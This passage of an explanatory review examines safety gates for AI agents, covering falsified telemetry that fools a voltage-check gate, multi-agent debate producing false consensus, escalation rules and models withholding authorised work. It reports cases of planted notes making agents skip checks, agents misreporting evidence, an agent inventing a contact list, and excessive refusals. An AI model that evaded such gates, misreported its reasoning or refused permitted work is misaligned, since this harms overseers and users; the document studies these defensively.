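| Smart meters, used as a direct check | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Smart meters as a direct check, plus a trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

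A margin makes the gate reject any request whose predicted voltage is too close to the limit. This protects against small random errors, but an attacker who knows the margin can falsify the telemetry a little more so that the predicted voltage clears it. Even the 1% margin let through 22% of unsafe requests while rejecting every safe one. In ordinary use, a margin would reject fewer safe requests than in this test, where Xia placed them all within 1% of the limit.

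Reading the solar telemetry again failed for a simpler reason. The attacker controlled the channel and returned the same false values the second time. Adding a judge to a consensus gate has the same problem if that judge reads the same falsified log.

### Letting independent readings overrule the estimate

Independent readings helped much less when the gate only compared them with its estimate. A smart meter can be wrong by about 0.3%, so the attacker could hide a small falsification within that error at the few places that mattered. The direct check starts from the meter reading instead of the estimate of the present voltage. It adds the rise that the twin predicts from the action and rejects the request if the sum is over the limit.

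In an invented example, the voltage at a house is 103.7% of nominal, the falsified estimate is 103.4%, and the requested action will raise the voltage by 1.5 percentage points. The ordinary gate predicts 104.9%, just under the 105% limit, and approves the request, but the true result would be 105.2%. A meter at the house reads 103.6%, which is within its normal error of both the true voltage and the estimate, so comparing the reading with the estimate raises no alarm. The direct check adds 1.5 points to the meter reading, gets 105.1%, and rejects the request.

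The full gate adds a trial step that carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the change in voltage with the prediction. Under the attack, this gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests (95% interval 1.3% to 7.3%). It approved none that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percent.

But it also rejected 22% of safe requests, mostly those nearest the limit. The direct check alone rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit and only 1% of those more than 0.75% away. Adding meters has the same effect as adding judges to a panel that must be unanimous, since each one can wrongly block a request. When the number of meters rose from one to sixteen, the share of unsafe requests the full gate approved fell from 19% to 0.2%, but the share of safe requests it rejected rose from 11% to 37%.

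The rate of unsafe approvals also depended on which meters the gate read. Xia's gate reads the meters where the action is expected to raise the voltage most. When it instead read those with the highest estimated voltage, unsafe approvals under the direct check rose from 3.2% to 15%, because the attacker could make the voltage at the critical location look normal and so prevent the gate from reading the meter there.

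Xia compared checking the four readings directly with adding them to the measurements used for the estimate. Both methods were adjusted to reject about 10% of safe requests, which makes the direct check more permissive than in the table. On fresh cases, the direct check let through 8% of unsafe requests, compared with 32% when the readings were added to the estimate. The estimator weighs the four readings against the false measurements, and they typically removed only 16% of the error that the attack introduced. In the invented example, that would move the estimate from 103.4% to about 103.45%, and the gate would still approve the request.

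Blending did nearly as well as the direct check, at 10.4%, once Xia set the estimator to give the solar telemetry very little weight. That works only if someone knows in advance which channel to distrust. Blending did better than the direct check when the attacker controlled only the requesting group's telemetry, because the remaining true readings could correct for the false ones. The case for the direct check is therefore strongest when a whole channel may be false. When Xia tailored attacks to each gate, the first version of the independent gate approved 87% of unsafe requests and a corrected version approved 20%, compared with 78% for the gate that blended in the readings.

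### Innocent errors in the records

A grid's records can be wrong even without an attacker. The most troublesome error in Xia's tests was a wrong phase label. A feeder's load is shared among three separate circuits, called phases. If the records list a solar unit on the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place.

With such errors, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. The direct check alone lowered this to 28%, and the trial step alone lowered it to 21%. With both, the gate still approved 12% of unsafe requests and rejected 30% of safe ones. Xia counts those rejections as correct because the gate's model was wrong, but an operator would still have to deal with them.

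The smart meters helped less here because their readings, though independent of the solar telemetry, had to be interpreted using the phase labels in the same records. The trial step helps because it tests the predicted effect directly. But it often had to be small to be safe, which made the unexpected voltage change hard to distinguish from measurement noise.

Other small errors followed the same pattern. When a power line's resistance was higher than recorded, unsafe approvals fell from 24% with the ordinary gate to 10% with the full one. When a solar unit's voltage control was off but recorded as on, unsafe approvals fell from 12% to 3%. The largest errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, caused no unsafe approvals because the tests for bad data detected them. But with the switch error, the ordinary gate also rejected every safe request until someone corrected the record.

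Whether a source counts as independent depends on what has gone wrong. Rereading the solar telemetry was nearly useless against the attacker, but when the labels were wrong and the telemetry was accurate, it worked almost as well as the smart meters (29% of unsafe requests approved, compared with 28%).

### The agents often checked for themselves

Xia also ran three language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, as the agents that decide on requests. The models could consult the estimate and the twin, read up to twelve smart meters and carry out one trial step. Xia expected them to fail without a gate when telemetry was falsified, just as the ordinary gate had.

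The agents read smart meters in 89% to 100% of runs, noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the request. None of the 174 unsafe requests under attack led to a violation, whereas a simple script that accepted the estimate carried out all of them. Xia hadn't told the agents to check, but the tools labelled the source of each piece of information, which may have encouraged them. Their caution also limited the power they released in safe cases to 68% to 76% of the amount requested, compared with 96% for the script behind the independent gate.

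The habit was fairly easy to disturb. When a note in the data claimed that verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. Opus approved none. When phase labels were wrong, Haiku committed four violations and Sonnet one, each on 23 unsafe requests. Applying the independent gate to the three models' decisions removed seven of these eight violations and added none.

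In a second experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the independent gate as a tool. Haiku called it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Xia then made the gate's approval mandatory, and violations did not fall. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when using the gate was voluntary and 12 when it was mandatory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. The increases are small enough to be chance. Nearly all the violations came from requests the gate had approved, mostly under wrong phase labels, so requiring its approval couldn't prevent them.

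A mandatory check still matters for an agent that would otherwise skip it. A script that never called the checker caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, because the mandatory check kept it from doing anything.

### Do the results apply to other agents?

Xia's single-author study simulates one feeder, using one family of models and tools that Xia designed. It can show that a gate with low error rates on true evidence may approve nearly every unsafe request when the evidence is false, and the reasoning isn't specific to electricity. But the percentages depend on the set-up, which includes an attacker who knows the operator's model and measurements, and they may differ on a real grid. The study also can't show how often the records behind a coding or payment agent are wrong.

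The remedy may not carry over to AI agents as easily as the problem does. A second instrument can measure voltage. In the firewall case, a gate could query the database to check whether it holds only test data, instead of relying on the log. But there may be only one record of whether a manager authorised a deletion.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test in another domain. Its simulated agents restart jobs, move data and change access rights. Two small models review each proposal, and both must approve it. Zheng and colleagues varied whether the second reviewer was a different model and whether it read a separate copy of the data with its own update process. The pairs approved the following shares of the 849 unsafe proposals.

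| | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source cut unsafe approvals by 41 percentage points, compared with 11 for changing the model. A second source helped most when it was up to date and the first was not. In that case, with two different models, approvals fell from 82% to 7%. When every source was out of date, the pair with an independent source still approved 41%.

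These reviewers were weak, so the comparison is limited evidence about stronger ones. A single model reading the shared source approved 64% to 75% of unsafe proposals. Independent evidence also doesn't help a reviewer that can't interpret it. The effect did not appear on questions about financial tables, where one reviewer rejected every answer and the other approved 17% of unsafe answers with the corrupted table and 20% with the correct one.

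Evidence that is true when reviewers check it can become false before the action runs. In a live test with a real database, Zheng and colleagues changed the data after the last check and before the action. Every gate that relied only on reviewers then allowed the same 12 unsafe actions in 36 runs. A deterministic check of all the safety conditions inside the database operation allowed none in 216 runs. Such a check is possible only where the database can evaluate every condition.

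Rule layers seldom shared a judge's mistakes in Yang's tests, but they have no special protection against a false record. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that a checker without a language model still inherits the faults of any connection through which it reads the same data. If the same person wrote the checker and configured the agent, both may also contain the same misunderstanding of the task.

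Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, found this in their own financial assistant. Asked about NVIDIA's revenue, it answered with sample figures for AMD, and its validator passed the answer because the numbers matched the notes the assistant had used. In a controlled test, the researchers changed one figure in each of 60 passages from company filings and had a small model answer a question about each passage five times. Average agreement among the five answers was 0.55 with the true passages and 0.59 with the altered ones, so it did not reveal the change. Accuracy fell from 50% to zero, almost inevitably, because the true figure was no longer in the passage.

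Checking answers against the altered passage caught 35% of the wrong ones, those with a figure that didn't appear in the passage. Checking against the original passage caught 77%, which is an upper limit because Rajpurohit and colleagues already knew the original was correct. Agents seem to find it harder to question plausible values than obvious faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59%.

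Agents may also misuse independent evidence once they have it. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), language models classified network traffic from the outputs of several tools, some of them corrupted. When the models followed the corrupted outputs, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. A statistical method for weighting the tools by reliability made the results worse when two tools had the same fault, because it treated their agreement as a sign of reliability. Another version gave the models a separate score to help them resolve conflicts. In the 307 cases where they still adopted the corrupted answer, the score had always favoured the right one, yet in 88% of their explanations the models claimed that it supported the wrong one. A fixed rule that used the same score never made this mistake.

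Shared evidence can mislead reviewers even if every item in it is true. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, arranged accurate fragments of news so that they hinted at a rumour without stating it. For example, an agent read that a police officer was present when an attack began, and later that he had died, and concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents took a majority vote, and when a judge reviewed their reports alongside the same posts. Checking each post against its source would not have helped, since the posts were accurate. A monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the conclusion worked better, raising the accuracy of four models' decisions by 6 to 29 percentage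 points.

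## Does letting the models discuss a decision make their agreement more reliable?

The judges in Yang's and Kohli's tests voted separately, so none of them could point out what another had overlooked. Many systems add a discussion, often called *multi-agent debate*. Each model first answers alone. Then, for one or more rounds, it reads the other models' answers, usually with their reasons, and answers again. The same kind of voting rule as before then combines the final verdicts. Discussion can correct a judge's mistake before the vote, but it can also lead a correct judge to switch to a wrong answer.

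### One judge against two

In the earlier firewall case, suppose three judges must all approve the change. Judge A misreads the address range as the company's own network and approves, while B and C see that it covers the whole Internet and object. A reads their reasons, checks the range and objects too. The discussion has corrected an error that only A made, but the gate would have blocked the change anyway because one objection is enough.

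Now suppose that B and C both wrongly believe a blocked port is causing the timeouts, and only A sees the danger.

1. Voting separately, A objects while B and C approve. The gate blocks the change.
2. Each judge reads the others' verdicts and reasons. B and C each find that another judge agrees with their diagnosis, and A finds that two judges disagree with its own.
3. A changes its verdict to "approve".
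4. The gate counts three approvals and opens the database to the Internet.

The change would have passed by majority vote even without the discussion, but the final vote is now three to none instead of two to one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this kind of outcome *false consensus* in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. In a false consensus, several agents come to agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. They attribute this to models sharing errors from the start and to models conforming to each other during the discussion.

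A might also have persuaded B and C, since they could check for themselves that the range covers every address. According to *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), discussion can correct a wrong majority if the members who are right voice their dissent, but it can end in a wrong consensus if they keep quiet.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often agents in a minority give in to the majority, using copies of the small open model Qwen3-8B. In ordinary debate on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, agents in a correct minority gave in to a wrong majority 41.7% of the time, and agents in a wrong minority gave in to a correct majority 79.3% of the time. Agents also gave in more often when the majority was right on three other tests.

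That asymmetry improves accuracy, but it doesn't make a gate that requires unanimity safer. Suppose three independent judges have the 10% error rates from the multiplication argument, and a judge that disagrees with the other two switches to their answer at the TruthfulQA rates.

| Gate with three judges | Unsafe actions that pass | Safe actions that the gate stops |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, separate votes | 0.1% | 27.1% |
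| Unanimous, after discussion | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| Majority, separate votes | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The gate allows an action only if all three judges approve it. On 2.7% of unsafe actions, two judges approve and one objects. If discussion makes the lone objector switch to approval 41.7% of the time, the gate lets through another 1.1% of unsafe actions. Correcting a lone judge that wrongly approves prevents no misses, because the other two already block the action. Discussion does reduce false alarms. If lone judges always switched to the verdict of the other two, the gate would behave like a majority vote.

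The rates in this calculation and most of the evidence on discussion come from exam questions. Few experiments have asked models to approve or block an action.

### Groups that start right and groups that start wrong

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tested groups of 6 to 24 agents on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Each agent answered alone and then had three chances to revise after seeing how many others had chosen each option. On TruthfulQA, the final consensus was right 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, when most agents started with the right answer, and 0% to 32% of the time when most started with a wrong one. The gap on ARC was similar. A correct minority lost 71% to 100% of the time, though this was measured on only 5 to 21 questions per run. Larger groups did no better.

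Hu also gives a simple model of the tipping point. Let *p* be the share of agents that start right, and μ the share of the wrong agents that choose the most popular wrong answer. If agents follow the most common answer, the right one wins when *p* > μ(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > μ / (1 + μ)

Hu measured an average μ of 0.61, which puts the tipping point at 38%, or 37% after a small adjustment for the agents' confidence. The right answer can win with less than half the agents because the agents who are wrong split their votes. But when judges can only approve or block, all the wrong judges agree, so μ is 1 and the tipping point rises to 50%. In this model, a group with 40% of its members right would reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question but make the wrong decision when approving or blocking an action. Hu treats the model as illustrative, although its tipping point fell near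 the one in the experiments.

The agents saw only vote counts, so these results show how vote counts influence agents but not how good arguments would. In a related test with a single model, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the reverse answer when told that three others had chosen it.

Hu points out that a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter that blocks only harmful revisions would have to detect whether the first answer was right. The best available signals, such as the model's confidence or its internal activations, ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 64% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter that caught about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the helpful ones.

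### How much does discussion add to a vote?

In theory, discussion may not make the models' agreement any more reliable. *Debate or Vote* (2025) assumes that during debate, each agent's belief in the right answer may rise or fall but stays the same on average. For example, an agent that gives the right answer a 60% chance might move to 80% or 40% with equal probability. Under this assumption, majority voting accounts for most of the gain that people attribute to debate. The result may not hold if agents update their beliefs differently.

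Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested debate on three small open models. Three copies of each model answered questions on knowledge, morals and safety, then revised their answers over three rounds of debate. The control was the same except that the copies never saw each other's answers. For two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a majority vote on the first answers, and for the third the gain was too small to be sure of. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than in the control.

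*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger case for consensus. It compared seven ways of reaching a decision, using three Llama 3 agents with different expert roles. On three tests of knowledge, agents working towards a shared answer scored an average of 2.8 percentage points higher than agents that voted. Voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher on three tests of reasoning, with leads of 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on multi-step questions.

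Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus helps with knowledge because several agents check each fact before accepting it, while voting leaves room for different lines of reasoning. However, the agents talked to each other under both methods, for an average of 1.4 rounds before reaching consensus and about three rounds before a vote. The experiment therefore compares two ways of ending a discussion, and its results don't show whether either is better than voting without discussion.

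Two of their smaller results are relevant to gates. Some of the reading questions had no answer in the passage, and on those consensus did better than voting, with stricter forms of consensus doing best. Requiring unanimity may therefore help when the right response is to decline. But when agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision.

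Longer discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy on the multi-step questions. Having every agent draft its own answer before reading the others' raised accuracy by 3.3%, and limiting communication to each other's latest solutions raised it by 7.4%. Both changes leave the agents more independent than free discussion.

### Which models change their answers?

A useful participant in a discussion changes its answer when it is wrong and keeps it when it is right. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) measured both tendencies in ten models using multiple-choice questions with four options. After a model answered, it received a message written as if by a user, suggesting either a wrong option or the right one.

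| Model | Drops a right answer after a wrong suggestion | Accepts the right answer after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |

SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, so in a discussion it would only repeat what it had read. Gemma3-4B was more likely to abandon a right answer than to accept a correction. These are older or very small models, and a suggestion from a user may influence them more than one from another model, so the figures can't be used to predict how current judges would behave. They do show that developers need to test both whether a model accepts corrections and whether it abandons right answers, because a model that readily accepts corrections may also accept wrong suggestions.

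A judge's stated reason for changing its verdict is weak evidence that an argument persuaded it. Batra and colleagues made models answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer already matched the final one in 65% of the cases where debate changed the answer, compared with 22% in the control. Much of the reasoning that followed therefore seems to elaborate a choice the model had already made. However, the reasoning in the messages the models read influenced them more than the bare answers did.

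### Three things called diversity

Developers try to make discussion more productive by varying the participants. They may give copies of one model different role prompts, sample one model repeatedly, or use different models.

*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) tested role prompts by telling three copies of Qwen2.5-14B to act as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. Their written reasoning on 100 school mathematics problems was converted into vectors by a text-embedding model, which represents meaning as directions in space. The average similarity was 0.888, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The paper concludes that role prompts change the wording more than the substance. However, the experiments didn't measure copies without roles, and three solutions to the same problem will look alike anyway. Two solutions can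 also be nearly identical except for the step that makes one wrong.

Kaesberg and colleagues' results give another reason to distrust text similarity. Telling agents to be critical raised accuracy by only 1.1%, while restricting their communication raised it by 7.4%, even though both changes lowered the similarity of the agents' answers to about 0.84.

The *Representational Collapse* paper also let agents read excerpts of each other's work, then gave more weight to those whose reasoning differed most from the others'. This scored 87%, against 84% for an ordinary majority vote over five samples, but the result is not evidence that the weighting works. In a second run, both methods scored 85%. With a different embedding model and 50 of the problems, the weighted vote scored 80% and the ordinary one 86%.

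Repeated sampling did help in the same tests. Voting over five samples from the model raised accuracy from 82% to 84% in the first run and from 79% to 85% in the second. But sampling helps only if the answers vary. With the randomness set to zero, each of the three small models that Nee and colleagues tested gave the same answer all three times on over 99% of questions.

With several different models, at least one is more likely to have the right answer, but a vote may not select it. When Nee and colleagues gave questions to seven models, at least one model was right on 99.8% of them. The most common answer was right on only 88.6%, while the best single model scored 95.3%. Weighting each model's vote by its past accuracy in the subject raised the panel's score to 96.2% without discussion, but measuring that accuracy required questions with known answers. Discussion didn't solve the problem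 in Hu's tests, where groups of three different models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA and their best members scored 71% to 77%.

Reid and colleagues describe a case in which agents from different companies reinforced each other's mistake while doing real work. In the AI Village, a public experiment, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

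### What the first verdicts preserve

Two experiments tested something closer to what a gate does. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models rated 25 records of an agent committing sabotage, then discussed them in groups of three. Their individual ratings became more accurate, by a small but statistically clear amount. But because every record analyzed contained sabotage, the ratings would also have improved if discussion had simply made the models more suspicious. That added suspicion would cause false alarms on honest work.

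Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven AI models from seven companies judge whether 600 programs were correct, and checked their verdicts by running the programs. The judges voted blind, then went through three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasons. On the 291 programs with a readable verdict from every judge in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority. Before the discussion, at least one judge had dissented from two thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous.

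Conformity explains only part of this. When Shu asked the judges to look again without showing them anyone else's verdict, unanimity rose 80% as much as it did with discussion. Showing them the verdicts without reasons raised this to 92%. A second look alone removed most of the disagreement in Shu's test, although Reid and colleagues recommend asking agents to reconsider their positions as a defence against false consensus. The programs that dropped out were more contested, so the 291 that remained are easier than average.

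If judge A approves only because B and C did, its approval adds no evidence to theirs. Batra and colleagues found that three agents in twelve-round debates together provided close to one independent vote, while agents that never communicated stayed considerably more independent. A safety check that counts the final verdicts from such a debate as three separate approvals therefore overstates the evidence.

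Recording the judges' first verdicts preserves information that the final vote loses. Across all 600 programs, Shu's blind majority was right 65.3% of the time when the judges split four to three and 85.5% of the time otherwise. After discussion, both kinds of case can end in a unanimous vote. The first verdicts also let a developer measure how often the judges miss the same actions and how often discussion turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

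Other evidence can also change the decision when judges disagree early on. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests, for every judge and program in turn. When the other votes were the judges' first verdicts, this changed the decision in 8 of 2,037 cases. All eight changes were improvements, but they involved only two programs. The replacement changed no decisions when the other votes were taken after any round of discussion.

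A unanimous gate could still let judges add objections during discussion but not withdraw them. An unsafe action would then pass only if every judge approved it at first and none objected later, so discussion could not increase misses. Discussion also could not reduce false alarms. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

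## Can disagreement tell a system when to call a human, and what does caution cost?

Shu's blind panel was right far more often when most of its judges agreed than when they split four to three, so a split is a natural signal for calling a human. Under *disagreement-triggered escalation*, the gate acts on a unanimous verdict and sends everything else to a person. This method can catch an error only if at least one judge avoids it.

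Suppose two judges each miss 10% of unsafe actions and share half of those misses. Both object to 85% of the unsafe actions, they split on 10%, and both approve the remaining 5%. Even a human who settles every split correctly never sees that 5%. A gate that requires unanimous approval would already block the 10% on which the judges split, so calling a human instead catches no additional unsafe actions. The only gain is that the human can approve safe actions that one judge wrongly blocked.

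### When both reviewers are wrong together

In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this blind spot on 82,332 network traffic records. Their two reviewers were classical classifiers, not language models. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, and the other was *k*-nearest neighbours, which compares a record with the five most similar ones in its training data. Each rated a record's severity as normal, low, medium or high. The dangerous error is an *under-prediction*, which rates a record as less severe than it is.

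Each classifier was wrong on just under 20% of the records. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of records, but both were wrong on 13.4%, or 3.53 times as many. The correlation between their errors (phi) was 0.61. When the two disagreed, the system took the more severe rating. It still made 17,000 errors, and the classifiers had agreed on the wrong rating in 57.2% of them. They had also agreed in 90.6% of the 1,793 errors where the rating was too low, and a monitor that looks for disagreement would have missed that 90.6%.

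The 90.6% figure understates how useful disagreement was, because it covers only the errors that remained after the system had used disagreement to correct others. Averaging the classifiers' probabilities gave about 3,950 under-predictions, and the paper's figures imply that the classifiers disagreed on about 2,330, or roughly 59%, of these dangerous errors. Taking the more severe rating when the classifiers disagreed corrected nearly all of those 2,330 but added about 3,350 over-predictions.

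The system also sent an analyst 5,590 records that both classifiers had rated "normal", but with probabilities spread over several ratings. If the analyst rated them all correctly, the under-prediction rate would fall from 2.18% to 1.70%, with about one under-prediction caught for every 14 records reviewed. McDonnell and colleagues also trained a small model to put the riskiest records at the front of the analyst's queue.

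Neither remedy clearly beat a better single classifier. CatBoost, a standard method that builds many decision trees in sequence, had an under-prediction rate of 2.13% with extra weight on rare classes. That is about the same as the pair's rate without an analyst. CatBoost also identified 96.2% of the high-severity records, compared with 74.4% for the pair.

### Do better reviewers raise fewer alarms?

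McDonnell and colleagues argue that the blind spot grows as reviewers improve, because stronger models agree more often, including when they are wrong. They tested this by enlarging the random forest on the network data and on hospital records. In the hospital task, the classifiers predicted whether patients with diabetes would be readmitted.

| | Network, smaller forest | Network, larger forest | Hospital, smaller forest | Hospital, larger forest |
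|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest's accuracy | 80.3% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 48.7% |
| Records on which the classifiers disagreed | 15.3% | 13.8% | 45.3% | 45.0% |
| Phi | 0.584 | 0.612 | 0.279 | 0.283 |
| Share of errors made under agreement | 55.5% | 57.2% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| Under-predictions, before any human review | 1.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 13.8% |

Every row changed in the predicted direction, but only slightly. The hospital phi rose by 0.004, well within its margin of error of about 0.013. On the network data, the larger forest also used 30 features instead of 37, so its size may not explain the difference. Kim et al. and Goel et al. studied language models and provide much better evidence that stronger models share more mistakes.

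When McDonnell and colleagues replaced one reviewer, a *k*-nearest neighbours model, with a support vector machine, another standard classifier, the effects were larger and went in opposite directions on the network and hospital data. On the network data, phi fell to 0.52 and under-predictions fell by 0.64 percentage points, although overall accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. On the hospital data, phi rose from 0.28 to 0.70 and under-predictions rose by 3.1 points. A developer can't tell from the type of model alone whether a new reviewer will disagree at the right moments.

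### Acting only when one answer remains

Three judges that approve an action may each be 60% or 99% confident, but a vote count discards that difference. *Conformal prediction* uses the judges' confidence levels, along with labelled cases, to calculate how confident they must be before the system can rule out an answer.

1. Collect *n* cases with known right answers. For each case, have every judge give a probability to every possible answer, and average the judges' probabilities.
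2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the average probability of its right answer. A high score means that the judges thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose probability is at least 1 minus the threshold. If exactly one answer remains, act on it. Otherwise, call a human.

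With 99 labelled cases and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-smallest score. Suppose it is 0.90, so the system keeps any answer with a probability of at least 10%. If the judges give "approve" 93% and "block" 7%, only "approve" remains and the action runs. If they give 85% and 15%, both answers remain and a human decides, even if every judge voted to approve.

The method works because the score of a new case from the same source as the 99 labelled ones is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and when it is, the system keeps the right answer. The judges don't have to be accurate or independent, or report their confidence correctly, but the cases must satisfy *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the new case with any of the labelled ones wouldn't change the odds. An action designed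 to fool the judges violates that assumption, and so does a new kind of task.

The guarantee also applies only to the full set of cases. The right answer is kept in 95% of them, but the share of automatic decisions that are right can be lower. Suppose a system acts on 100 cases out of 1,000 and escalates the other 900. Under the guarantee, the right answer can be ruled out in 50 of the 1,000 cases, and all 50 could be among the 100 the system acted on.

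This problem is worse when unsafe actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, a gate could wrongly rule out "block" for every unsafe action and still stay well within its 5% error allowance. A developer could instead calibrate on unsafe actions alone, but to limit misses to 0.1% using the formula in step 3, they would need at least 999 labelled unsafe actions. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list, so the gate can never rule out "block" and has to send every action to a human.

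### Three agents and 586 wrong agreements

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the method to debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models discussed ten-option exam questions in eight subjects over four rounds. Half of the questions in each subject were used for calibration, leaving 4,158 for testing. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of these, and 23.9% of the disagreements ended in a unanimous wrong answer. Including the questions on which they agreed from the start, the models gave 586 unanimous wrong answers.

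At α = 5%, more than one answer remained for 480 of the 586 wrong unanimous answers (81.9%), so the rule would have sent them to a human. It would also have sent 1,095 of the 3,434 questions on which the models unanimously agreed on the right answer (31.9%). A reviewer would get more than two needless referrals for each wrong agreement caught. The error rate would fall from 14.6% among all unanimous answers to about 4.3% among those not referred.

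The results varied widely by subject. In chemistry, the rule flagged 82.5% of the wrong agreements and only 18.8% of the right ones. In law, it flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements and 95.9% of the right ones, which is close to sending everything to a human. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of 35 wrong agreements, because the models' confidence was usually high even when their answers were wrong.

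A much simpler rule, escalating whenever the top answer's average probability was below 95%, did about as well as the conformal rule. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but say the conformal rule's advantages are its guarantee and the list of plausible answers it gives the reviewer. If a gate can only approve or block, though, the reviewer learns nothing from a list that contains both answers.

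Some descriptions of the 81.9% figure overstate it. *Why Consensus Is Not Correctness in Multi-Agent AI*, an essay by one of the study's authors, describes these cases as intercepted before any automated action, but the figure comes from looking back at the final round. The system that Wang and colleagues propose acts as soon as a single answer remains, so it may already have acted on some of the 480 cases in an earlier round. The guarantee covers only a round chosen in advance. The essay also claims that the chance of error is bounded when the system acts, which the theorem doesn't establish.

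A conformal rule can catch a wrong agreement only if the judges assign enough probability to the right answer. If a falsified log makes all three judges 99% confident that a database holds only test data, the rule keeps only that answer, and the deletion goes ahead without human review.

### Withholding work that was safe

A gate can avoid nearly all misses by holding almost every action. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) measures how strongly language models tend to do this. Each of its 106 scenarios describes an agent about to act at work and the evidence available at that moment, and the model decides whether the action may proceed. The benchmark counts asking for approval as holding the action, which affects the error rates, as it did in Yang's tests.

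Across 30 configurations of models from several companies, models wrongly withheld an authorised action 471 times (28.1% of opportunities) and wrongly allowed an unsafe one 15 times (1.0%). They had nearly equal opportunities for both errors. The share of authorised actions withheld ranged from 10.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, both without extended reasoning. A gate that required approval from every model in a group would withhold at least as many authorised actions as the strictest model in that group.

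Some scenarios resemble a well-known scandal but reverse the facts. When an agent tried to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients using a method that a legal review had found unlawful, all 30 configurations held the action. Twenty-four also held the reversed version, in which the agent tried to send one notice and signed checks confirmed the legal basis, the recipient's records and due process. All 30 held a credit-limit increase whose fairness checks were complete and signed, so there was no disagreement to alert anyone to the mistake.

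The size of the imbalance depends on how Serdar and Mertayak labelled and selected the scenarios. When they replaced their own labels with the majority view of three human raters, the rates became 41.1% and 0.36%. When they left out 17 scenarios to which their software had automatically added a risk flag, the rates were 19.4% and 1.25%. They couldn't rule out that the authorised scenarios were harder to judge. The fixed prompt also told models to ask a human about actions that were external, sensitive or costly, so a model that held the credit-limit increase may have been following that instruction.

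### A million actions a day

These scenarios were deliberately difficult, and most of an agent's work is routine. But even a low false-alarm rate produces many escalations when nearly all actions are safe. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are unsafe, and the gate escalates 3% of safe actions and 90% of unsafe ones. Human reviewers would then receive about 30,000 safe actions and 90 unsafe ones each day, or about one unsafe action in every 334. At 30 seconds per action, the reviews would take about 250 hours, which is six hours of work a day for about 42 people.

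With the same daily traffic, the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage classifier imply that its full pipeline would stop about 4,000 safe actions and 83 unsafe ones. Its more cautious first pass alone would stop ten more unsafe actions, for a total of 93, but it would also stop about 81,000 more safe ones, for a total of about 85,000.

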